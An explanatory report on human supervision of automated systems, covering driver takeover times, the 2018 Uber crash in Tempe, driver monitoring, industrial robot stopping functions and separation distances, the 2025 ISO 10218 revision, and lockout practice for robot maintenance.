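Many experiments also put people under pressure, which makes them respond faster. Eriksson and Stanton instead asked 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 to take over at 70 mph in normal simulated traffic, with no emergency, according to Claims Journal (2017). Those busy with a second task took longer to resume control. A long takeover time in such conditions isn't necessarily bad, because a driver may sensibly check her mirrors before steering.

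More warning is not always better. If the road ahead looks clear, a driver may think an early request to take over is a false alarm. In an earlier experiment that varied the warning time, drivers were most satisfied with seven seconds, while nine seconds led them to pay more attention to their other task.

### Ten seconds' warning and two seconds' warning

At 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, a car travels 300 metres during a ten-second handover, so the system has to detect the problem 300 metres ahead. The Uber test car in the Tempe crash, described below, had a laser sensor with a range of just over 100 metres and a radar with a range of 180 metres. At 30 metres per second, the car would have covered 180 metres in six seconds. Newer sensors have a longer range, but a lorry or a bend can still hide an obstacle until the car is close.

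Ten seconds' notice is realistic when the car can predict its limit from a map, such as the end of the motorway section it is allowed to use, and such a car could give even more. In one experiment, 16 drivers controlled their speed better and understood the traffic better after 50 seconds' notice than after five.

Suppose a load falls off a lorry and lands 60 metres ahead, two seconds away. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond will hit it at full speed. Even a driver who was watching and brakes after one second has already travelled 30 of the 60 metres. If she then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, she hits the load at about 74 km/h. Automatic brakes that start immediately at the same strength would stop the car in 56 metres.

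A Level 3 car has to deal with a fallen load by itself, because its driver is allowed to be watching a film. In a Level 2 car, the driver is responsible for the same hazard, and seeing the load slip before it falls helps her a great deal.

The car can also give the driver more time by slowing down during the handover. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 200 metres in the ten seconds instead of 300 and slows to 10 metres per second. Drivers behind then need to notice that it is slowing.

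### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

People take over from a machine when something has gone wrong, and the better the machine works, the less practice they get. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft, long before partly automated cars were on sale. In Bainbridge's account, the designer sees the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and to watch everything else.

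Those remaining tasks are the hardest. An operator who takes over an unstable process needs more skill than usual, but physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced. She also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act on very little information.

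Watching for rare events is also difficult. In tests, people miss more signals as time passes, though they still notice many of them. Bainbridge put this too strongly in citing experiments by Mackworth, published in 1950, as showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour. A road also offers more to look at than a dial, but the decline starts early, and a commute can easily last half an hour.

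The NTSB reviewed later research and found the same weakness among people monitoring simulated industrial systems and air traffic, and it was worse when the automation rarely failed. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check a system too little because it has worked well so far. The NTSB had also found inattention and overreliance on the software in fatal or damaging crashes of Level 2 cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. These findings are consistent with the experiments, but crash investigations can't show how common the problem is among drivers who don't crash.

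There is less evidence of lost skill in driving. Someone who uses automation only on motorways still practises on every other road, and a motorist can understand a street much faster than an operator can understand a chemical plant. Bainbridge worried that the plants of her time depended on people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. People who learn to drive in a car that does most of the driving would be in the same position as those later operators.

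Better automation can reduce total danger even if it makes supervision worse. The invented figures below show how this could happen over 10,000 miles.

| How often the software makes a dangerous mistake | Mistakes | Share the driver fails to correct | Uncorrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 miles | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Every 100 miles | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Every 10,000 miles | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

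The car in the middle row is the most dangerous because it is good enough to make its driver complacent but still makes a hundred mistakes. The driver of the best car is a poor supervisor but is still the safest of the three. To tell which row a real car belongs in, researchers would have to measure both how many mistakes it makes and how many of them the driver misses.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. A safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, sat behind the wheel. Her instructions were to watch the road with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

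The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera in the cabin.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Was still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Was still looking down |
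| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Was still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision but held back from braking | Was still looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to hold back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
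| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had detected Herzberg in good time but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

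Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking, to prevent hard stops for false alarms. The operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but the car did not warn her that the delay had started. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, about how long people take to press a button when they hear a sound.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put the phone. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but its records showed she had not touched it just before the crash.

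The show was already playing when the car left for public roads, and about a quarter of an hour into the trip she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She chose to watch television, but so many uneventful trips may have convinced her that the car did not need watching. Automation complacency fits her lapse better than Mackworth's half-hour limit does, because her attention did not simply fade after a long period of watching.

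Uber had made the job harder. It used to put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events, but in autumn 2017 it gave both tasks to one operator so that it could run more cars. She could drive for four and a half hours before a compulsory break. Supervisors had video from the cabin cameras but rarely watched it, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. When managers did check, usually after a report of misconduct, they found 18 operators across the company who had broken the phone rules, and dismissed nine of them.

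Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. In the simulations, the car's automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research, an independent British test centre, also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy with a bicycle or slow down considerably before hitting it.

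The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, according to the safety magazine ISHN. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that Arizona prosecutors had already said Uber was not criminally liable.

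### How driver monitoring works

A driver-monitoring system estimates whether the driver is paying attention. The simplest kind measures force on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand there while she reads. A better system points a camera at her face, often with infrared light so it works at night. Software finds her head and eyes, estimates where she is looking and starts a timer when her gaze leaves the road. If she looks away for too long, the system sounds an alert. Some systems then make the alert louder, slow the car or stop her from using the automation for the rest of the trip.

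Uber installed such a camera after the crash. When an operator looked away for several seconds, it immediately alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. The Tempe data give some idea of how much this could have helped. The operator last looked away six seconds before impact, so an alert with a three-second limit would have sounded three seconds before impact. To stop in time, she would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact. She would have had only about one second to look up, understand the scene and press the brake.

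The alert would have been more useful earlier. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Seven alerts might have persuaded her to put the phone away, and the reports might have led a supervisor to call her in. The NTSB judged that the camera and a second operator began to address Uber's failings, but it based this on the design, not on a comparison of operators with and without the camera.

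A camera can measure where a driver looks but not what she notices, so it is much better at catching a driver who watches television than one who stares at the road while thinking about work. Bainbridge described a similar problem with the written logs that plants used to keep operators alert. People can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The limit on how long a driver can look away before an alert is also a compromise. At 30 metres per second, a driver who looks away for three seconds misses 90 metres of road. A shorter limit would set off alerts when she checks her mirrors, and she might learn to ignore the alerts. After the Florida crash, the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 cars for better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. Most described their plans and current efforts in reply.

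### Whether better alerts and training are enough

Many engineers think that supervision fails because cars support their drivers badly and that better design can fix this. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will take to respond and add the extra time she needs. A driver watching the road might get seven seconds' warning, and one absorbed in a game twelve. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) similarly argues for adapting the takeover request to the driver's state, her mental workload and the situation.

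A car could also spread the request over several stages. *When there is no rush to take over* tested a sequence of information, warning and command in a simulator with 32 drivers who had to take over before a freeway exit. This seems sensible, because the exit is known long in advance and the driver can finish what she is doing.

These proposals should make planned takeovers safer, but they can't help when a hazard leaves less time than the driver needs. If a load falls onto the road two seconds ahead of the car, it doesn't help to predict that the driver needs twelve. Predictions will also be wrong for some people, and the slowest drivers, who most need the extra time, are the hardest to predict from an average. Liang and colleagues want tests on real roads and in more varied conditions.

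Training can restore skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise in a simulator. She thought training should teach general strategies, since nobody can rehearse a fault that the designers haven't foreseen. People who supervise the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice at work.

Training is less effective against lost attention. The operator in Tempe had completed about three weeks of training, and Uber's course had trainees avoid motorised dummies that stepped into the road. She knew how to respond to a pedestrian, and Uber had rewarded her performance in late 2017, but none of this helped while she was looking at the console. More frequent breaks and a second person in the car would address inattention more directly, but they cost more, and a private owner can't be expected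 to hire a second driver.

Bainbridge accepted that people can take over a process that will stay safe for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses may be enough. But she wrote that a failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

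Uber changed the supervision and the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car again and later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also left Volvo's automatic braking switched on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact, without any action by the operator.

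## How industrial robots stop before they hurt someone

Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds, and industrial robots normally have one. Suppose a worker two metres from a moving arm walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second to pick up a dropped part, while the arm moves towards her at 1 metre a second. They will meet in 0.77 seconds. A supervisor who needs a second to notice and press a stop button is too late, even if the arm then stops instantly. The first protection is therefore a safety system that detects the worker and stops the arm without waiting for anyone to act. People exercise control earlier, when they place the sensors, set the speed limits and decide how the robot may restart.

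### From sensor to brake

A safety stop starts with a sensor that detects people. A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and a hand that interrupts one of them triggers a stop. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the floor near the robot and measures the distance to whatever it hits. *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of an ABB safety manual, describes how an engineer connects the sensor's output to a safety input on the robot's controller, which starts the stop when the sensor is triggered. The motors and brakes then bring the arm to rest. The safety circuits usually have two channels, so one can still stop the robot if the other fails.

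A light curtain typically responds in 10 to 20 milliseconds. A laser scanner takes closer to 100, because it usually has to detect an object in two sweeps, so that a speck of dust doesn't stop the line. The safety controller adds perhaps 10 to 30 milliseconds. Braking takes longest, from about a tenth of a second for a small, slow arm to a second or more for a large one with a heavy load. These are rough figures, and engineers have to use the longest times their own equipment can take. An arm that needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake comes to rest after 0.4 seconds, which is less than the 0.55 seconds the volunteers in the two-button test took to press a button.

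### Protective and emergency stops

The safety system triggers a protective stop automatically, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. Robot makers warn customers not to rely on the button. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* and the ABB manual both describe the emergency stop as a complementary measure, not a safeguard. The button is useful for trouble the sensors can't detect, such as smoke or a sleeve caught in a conveyor.

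ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, also requires protective stops to be more reliable than emergency stops. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition sets a default of performance level d for protective stops and level c for emergency stops. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level c allows up to three. The stricter level makes sense because a protective stop may have to work many times a day, with nobody ready to step in if it fails.

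Stops also differ in what happens to the motors' power. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots, a Danish maker of small robot arms, uses as follows.

| Stop category | Motor power | What the arm does | Use at Universal Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
| 1 | Off once the arm is still | Slows down along its planned path | Emergency stops and some faults |
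| 2 | Stays on | Slows down and holds its position | Protective stops triggered by a sensor |

If a robot's power is cut at once, its motors can no longer slow the arm under control. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joints keep turning under their own inertia, so the brakes have to act as soon as the power is cut. The arm can also leave its planned path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, and might hit something beside it. A controlled stop avoids this, but it is the wrong choice if the motors or software have failed.

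The difference between category 0 and category 1 stops is not always sharp. One ABB controller cuts the power supply immediately but uses the turning motors as generators, which helps the brakes. The company says this gives the shortest possible stopping time and distance. ABB's customers can also set protective and emergency stops to either category, so two robots in the same factory may stop differently when someone presses the emergency stop button.

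In a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, so a fault could set the arm moving again. The safety system therefore monitors the stopped arm and triggers an immediate stop if it detects movement, according to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. Leaving the power on lets the robot restart faster and slows the wear on its electrical parts.

### How far away a person has to be

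With speed and separation monitoring, the robot stays far enough from people that it can always stop in time. In a common arrangement that OSHA describes, the robot slows down when someone enters an outer zone and stops if she comes closer. The minimum distance comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out term by term:

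S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the distance the person covers from when they are detected until the robot stops. Sr is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and Ss is its braking distance. C, the sensor allowance, is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Zd allows for error in the person's measured position, and Zr for error in the robot's.

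Write Tr for the reaction time of the sensor and controller together, and Ts for the time the robot takes to stop. If the system measures the person's speed, it can add up her movement over the whole period Tr + Ts. Otherwise it assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, which gives

Sh = 1.6 × (Tr + Ts).

Sr is the robot's speed multiplied by Tr. The example uses the worker and the arm from the beginning, with a braking distance of 0.15 metres and a total of 0.2 metres for the three allowances. In the last column, a supervisor who presses a button after one second replaces the sensor.

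| Term | With a sensor (Tr = 0.1 s) | With a supervisor (Tr = 1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Sh, the person's movement | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m |
| Sr, the robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 1 = 1.00 m |
| Ss, braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C + Zd + Zr, allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| S, total | 1.09 m | 3.43 m |

The supervisor needs more than three times the distance, although the robot brakes equally well in both cases. The whole difference comes from the extra 0.9 seconds, during which the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres a second. Few factories could keep 3.43 metres clear around every arm, and even that distance is enough only if the supervisor never looks away.

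The robot's speed matters almost as much. If the arm moves at 2 metres a second and brakes at the same rate, it takes 0.6 seconds and 0.6 metres to stop, so S rises to 2.12 metres. At 0.25 metres a second, S is about 0.51 metres. This is why a robot that slows down when someone enters the outer zone can keep working with that person nearby.

The sensor allowance depends on the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. For light beams, an older edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, gives C = 8 × (d − 14), where C is the allowance and d is the size of that object, both in millimetres. A light curtain that detects a 14-millimetre finger needs no allowance, but one that detects only objects of 30 millimetres or more needs 128 millimetres, because a finger can pass between the beams before the hand interrupts one.

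The formula's result also depends on the speed assumed for the person. If the worker runs at 3 metres a second, she covers 1.2 metres instead of 0.64 before the arm stops, so S should be 1.65 metres. Hands can move faster than a walking person, so Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 2 metres a second for them. DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, also uses the normal walking speed for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional space, but requires extra distance for some applications.

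A fixed zone has to be large enough for the robot's worst case, even when the arm is moving slowly or away from the person. A system can instead recalculate the safe distance, S, whenever the arm or the person moves. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* did this, using laser sensors to keep an arm away from people.

Existing sensors don't distinguish driverless carts from people, so a robot arm slows down whenever a cart delivers parts. To save time, Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed letting machines come closer than people before the arm slows down. They tested thermal cameras, which detected people up to four metres away. But clothing and helmets hide much of a person's heat, so the system could mistake a person for a cart, and the arm may keep moving towards her. This is much more serious than mistaking a cart for a person, which loses the factory a few seconds.

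### When the robot may touch a person

Some tasks bring a worker so close to the arm that requiring even half a metre between them would keep the robot stopped all day. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch her while it is moving, as long as the contact is too weak to injure her. OSHA distinguishes two ways to achieve this. The arm may be so slow and light that it can't do much harm, or sensors in its joints may detect contact and make it slow down or stop.

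The limits depend on whether the person can move away. In a passing blow, or transient contact, the arm pushes her hand aside. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, it traps her hand against something solid, such as a table. If an arm travelling at a quarter of a metre a second stops within a tenth of a second of touching her, it moves about 13 millimetres in that time. A free hand moves with the arm, but a hand pressed against a steel table can't, so the arm squeezes it.

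A robot can keep a person's hand clamped even after stopping, because its brakes may hold the arm in place. A colleague may then need to move the arm without drive power to free the hand, and ISO 10218 has a clause on moving a robot this way.

The 2025 edition of the standard limits both force and pressure. Force matters most when a broad, padded part of the arm hits someone, and pressure matters most when an edge or point does. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre on a corner with an area of 0.1 square centimetres. According to OSHA, engineers are supposed to set the limits low enough to avoid pain, and to prevent contact with the face, temples and throat.

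Engineers have to measure the force of contact rather than trust the robot's label. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured it for an arm that tightened three screws on an engine block. They ran the arm into a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds, with the arm set to stop when the outside force on any joint exceeded a threshold. The arm's full speed was 1.6 metres a second, but using the stricter limits for clamping, they allowed it only 5 centimetres a second where it might hit the head, 10 for hands and 20 for thighs.

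Force limiting can therefore make a robot very slow. In the same experiment, the arm took 35 seconds to tighten the screws when it always moved at the lowest safe speed. With a laser scanner that let it speed up when nobody was near, it took 27 seconds. OSHA says companies commonly combine the two methods this way, so that the robot moves fast when people are far away and limits its force when they are close. The experiment used one worker and one task, so the time saved elsewhere could be quite different.

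### What the 2025 standard changed

The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, replacing the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, workpiece and program. Part 2 now contains most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, including the separation distance formula, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", which makers use to sell arms for work near people. Only a particular use of a robot can be collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a blade.

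The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set one level of reliability for almost all safety functions. The 2025 edition lists the functions separately and gives each a default level, which a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* adds that Part 1 divides robots into two classes and gives a method for measuring the maximum force of those in Class I. Class I robots are very weak and don't pose a significant hazard, and IBF Solutions says they can meet lower reliability requirements. Most industrial robots are in Class II.

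The standard also introduced a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift. Workers sometimes press the emergency button just to switch a robot off, and the normal stop lets them do this safely, without accidentally releasing the load.

The cybersecurity requirements are new too, though they apply only where security affects safety. Someone who gains access to a robot's controller could raise its speed limit or shrink its protective zone. The arm and sensors would look the same, and the robot would still stop when a worker approached, but too late. Ordinary tests of the emergency button would not reveal the change.

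On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard under its machinery law, so a manufacturer that follows it can now presume that its robot meets the safety requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions noted that Part 2 alone has more than 250 pages and won't make designers' work any easier. Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of mounting an arm on a moving platform, carrying molten metal or letting the public near the robot.

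### How a stop can fail

A dirty or blocked light beam normally makes a robot stop, since the controller can't distinguish dirt from a hand. Stopping is the safe response, but the restart can be dangerous. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the path was clear, and the robot resumed its program and hit him. The safety system had responded correctly to the beam, but it didn't check where the worker was. OSHA accepts an automatic restart only if the system can confirm that nobody is in the space. Many robot accidents happen during maintenance and programming rather than in normal operation.

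A sensor can also have a blind spot. Suppose a pallet always stands in the scanner's field, and an engineer excludes that spot so that the pallet doesn't stop the line. The scanner then can't detect a person who steps behind the pallet, and sends the same signal as it would for an empty floor.

Wrong settings are harder to notice than a broken sensor. If someone doubles the speed of the arm in the earlier example to meet a production target but leaves the zone at 1.09 metres, the zone is only about half the 2.12 metres the robot needs. A heavier workpiece has a similar effect because the arm takes longer to stop. OSHA recommends periodically remeasuring the stopping performance and comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings. A changed checksum shows that someone has altered a setting since the last inspection. A checksum can't show whether the original settings were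 right, and it doesn't change when only the workpiece does.

Some tools make force limiting almost useless. A robot that stops at the lightest touch can still cut someone if it is holding a knife, and a welding torch can burn someone without touching them. OSHA warns that even a robot that can carry only three kilograms can be part of a very dangerous application. In these cases, engineers have to cover the tool, put up a fence or keep people far enough away that the tool stops before they reach it.

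Stopping the arm doesn't necessarily make its load safe. If a gripper holds a metal casting by suction or an electromagnet, cutting all power may drop the casting on the person the stop was meant to protect. Designers can use a gripper that a spring keeps closed, or keep the gripper's supply on while they cut power to the arm. With the second solution, the emergency stop no longer switches everything off, so maintenance workers have to know that the gripper is still energised before they reach in.

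### Robots that fall when they stop

A robot arm bolted to the floor stays in place when its brakes close, but a two-legged robot can fall when its power is cut, because it needs its motors to keep its balance. A robot 1.7 metres tall that weighs 60 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, would land with about 530 joules of energy, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from almost 11 metres. Its head could land 1.7 metres from its feet, so it could hit a worker standing 1.2 metres away, who would be safe from the arm in the earlier example.

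The robot could instead stop walking and keep its balance, as in a category 2 stop. The worker's safety then depends on the balancing software, the motors and the battery, any of which may have caused the stop. The robot could also crouch or sit down before it cuts the power. If that takes two seconds, a person walking towards it covers 3.2 metres. A driverless car that brakes in a traffic lane has a similar problem, because its stop is also a manoeuvre that can go wrong.

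Existing standards largely fail to cover this hazard. A report on humanoid robots by the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most are written for robots that are fixed or can stand still without actively balancing. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to factories. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots.

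The proposal led to a project, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that balance on legs, wheels or anything else. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, which experts are still reviewing. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a robot component maker that is taking part in the project. On that timetable, the standard would appear in about mid-2028. Until then, a company can put such a robot behind a fence with a sensor at the gate, but this gives up much of the advantage of a machine that can walk wherever people do.

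### Robots run by learned models

A learned model can plan a new path for the robot each time, based on camera images. The separation formula still works because it uses the robot's speed and stopping time, not its planned path. A separate safety controller can enforce a speed limit and a boundary whatever the model commands. It needs no information about how the model works, and an engineer can test the controller without predicting every movement.

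Force limiting is harder to apply when a learned model controls the robot. Engineers usually measure contact forces in particular positions and at particular speeds before the robot starts work. A learned model may move the robot into a position that nobody tested, such as one that traps a worker's elbow against a cupboard. The robot may also pick up a screwdriver left on the table, which adds a sharp point to a blunt gripper. The company can set the speed low enough for the worst position within the robot's reach, but it then loses much of the time automation was supposed to save. Part 2 of the 2025 standard has no clause or annex devoted to machine learning, so designers have to deal with these cases in their general risk assessment.

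Learned models can also act as the sensor. Bricher and Müller compared four programs that find people in camera images, each trained on labelled photographs. The longest delay, including the time the robot took to slow down, ranged from 305 milliseconds for the fastest program to 812 for the slowest. A person walks 0.49 metres in the shorter time and 1.30 metres in the longer, so the slowest program would add more to the separation distance than the whole 1.09 metres in the earlier example. The programs' position errors ranged from about 6 to 77 centimetres, depending on the method and direction. The programs had trouble with outstretched arms and partly hidden bodies, and one didn't detect a person at all in certain poses.

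Even so, the slowest program saved slightly more time than the others. With it, the arm finished its screws in 22.8 seconds, over 15% faster than with the laser scanner, because the program could distinguish a thigh from a head and allow a different speed for each. Faster computers should reduce the delay. Missed people are a harder problem, because a program that overlooks someone sends the same signal as it would for an empty room, whereas a blocked light beam stops the robot. Bricher and Müller describe their system as an uncertified feasibility study. A factory could already use such a program to slow the arm early, if a certified scanner can still stop the arm when the program misses someone.

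## The work people still do inside robot cells

A robot cell consists of a robot, its fence and the machines it serves. Fences and scanners keep people away from a working robot, but someone still has to go near it when parts jam, grippers wear out or sensors get dirty. OSHA (1987) wrote that robots had brought a new type of employee into factories, the corrective maintenance worker, who is normally present while the robot runs. Workers inside a cell may have to do without some of the automatic protective stops, so their safety depends much more on their own and their colleagues' decisions.

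Engineers program the robot's movements and adjust them when the product changes. Operators change tools, clear jams and restart the robot after a fault. Technicians replace worn parts, recalibrate sensors and inspect the brakes and safety settings. Some tasks don't involve the robot, such as changing a lamp above it.

### Automatic and manual mode

In automatic mode, the robot runs its program at working speed with all its safeguards active. In manual mode, a trained person can stand inside the fence and move the robot with a teach pendant, a portable control panel, usually to teach it the positions it should reach. OSHA limits the robot's speed during this work to 250 millimetres a second. If the person takes 0.55 seconds to react, as people did in the two-button test, the arm moves about 14 centimetres in that time, compared with 55 centimetres at one metre a second.

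According to ANSI, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 calls for a mode selector that people can lock in each position, such as a switch with a removable key. A programmer who takes the key into the cell prevents a colleague from switching the robot to automatic while she is there. The standard also covers a manual high-speed mode, which can be useful for checking a program because a cable that hangs free at low speed may snag when the arm swings faster. However, the person watching has less time to get out of the way.

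The pendant often has a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if she lets go, and also if she squeezes harder, because a frightened person may clench her hand instead of opening it. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is in the loop for every movement. An emergency stop button, by contrast, has no effect until someone presses it.

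The enabling switch can't prevent a wrong command. OSHA warns that a programmer who tells the robot to move left may see it move to her right, because the robot's left depends on how it is mounted. In one accident the agency describes, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. The possible causes included a poor view of the robot and the lack of an enabling switch. Without a switch of her own, a second person in the cell depends on her colleague to let go in time.

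### Locking out the power

Switching a robot off protects the people inside only if nobody can switch it on again. In a lockout, a worker disconnects the machine from its energy supply, padlocks the switch and keeps the key. She then releases any stored energy, such as in a spring or air cylinder, and tries to start the machine to check that it stays still. Each person working in the cell adds a lock, so the power can't return until everyone has finished.

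In another of OSHA's examples, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. A lock on the switch would have prevented this.

US rules exempt some minor servicing during normal production from lockout. OSHA (2004) explained that the work must be routine, repetitive and integral to production. The employer must also protect the worker effectively in some other way. If any condition isn't met, OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* requires the employer to cut the power and make all hazardous energy safe. Wiping a nozzle after every twentieth part might qualify, but dismantling it to find a blockage probably would not.

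Technicians cannot lock out a robot for some tasks, because they may have to see it move to find out what is wrong with it. The agency wants the robot in manual mode for such work, though some safeguards that protect people in automatic mode may then be inactive.

### One jam from stop to restart

Suppose a robot takes metal brackets from a conveyor and places them in a press. One bracket arrives crooked and sticks between the gripper and the press. The controller detects that the gripper hasn't closed and stops the robot. An operator then has to make a series of decisions.

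| Stage | What happens | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The operator reads the fault message and looks through the fence | Whether the robot can safely try again or someone has to go in |
| Preparation | She stops the cell | Whether the job needs a lockout, and which machines it must include |
| Entry | She locks out the robot, press and conveyor, and tests that they are dead | Whether any energy remains, such as air pressure in the gripper |
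| Clearing | She pulls the bracket free | Where to stand in case the arm or gripper moves when the bracket comes loose |
| Inspection | She checks the gripper and the next few brackets | Whether she has fixed the cause or only removed one bad bracket |
| Restart | She leaves, removes her lock and closes the gate | Whether everyone is out, and whether the robot should resume where it stopped or begin a new cycle |

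The robot is standing still, so the operator can take as long as she needs over most of these decisions, but lost production puts her under pressure to hurry. If the cell makes a part every 30 seconds, a six-minute lockout means 12 fewer parts. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of accidents, because people in a hurry skip steps or fail to notice where their colleagues are. However, it says the most common problem is that workers become too familiar with the robot and put themselves in a dangerous position.

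OSHA's *Case Study 2* describes a jam at a car-parts factory, where robots greased suspension parts inside fenced cages. Opening the gate switched the machinery off but left it connected to its energy supply. A worker went in without locking anything out, which was the employer's usual practice, and tripped a light sensor while trying to free a jammed arm. The robot started moving, struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease.

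The employer argued that lockout was unnecessary because the robot couldn't move while the gate was open, and because anyone inside would notice a colleague closing the gate and pressing the start buttons. This is hard to reconcile with the accident, in which a sensor inside the cage set the robot off. The employer also said that cutting the power would erase the robot's memory. OSHA replied that the employer could rewire the robot or reload the program from another computer.

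A federal appeals court nevertheless held that the lockout rule didn't cover this job, because the start-up procedure's several steps, delays and audible warnings gave workers enough notice. The agency disagrees and expects such cases to be rare. Its position seems safer, since a warning helps only people who can get clear in time, and someone with an arm inside a jammed machine may not be able to.

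### Deaths and injuries in US records

The first known robot death in the United States was at a car plant in 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker and kept running. Nobody found the body for 30 minutes. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, looked for later cases in the national census of fatal work injuries. He searched the descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the results to confirm that a robot was involved.

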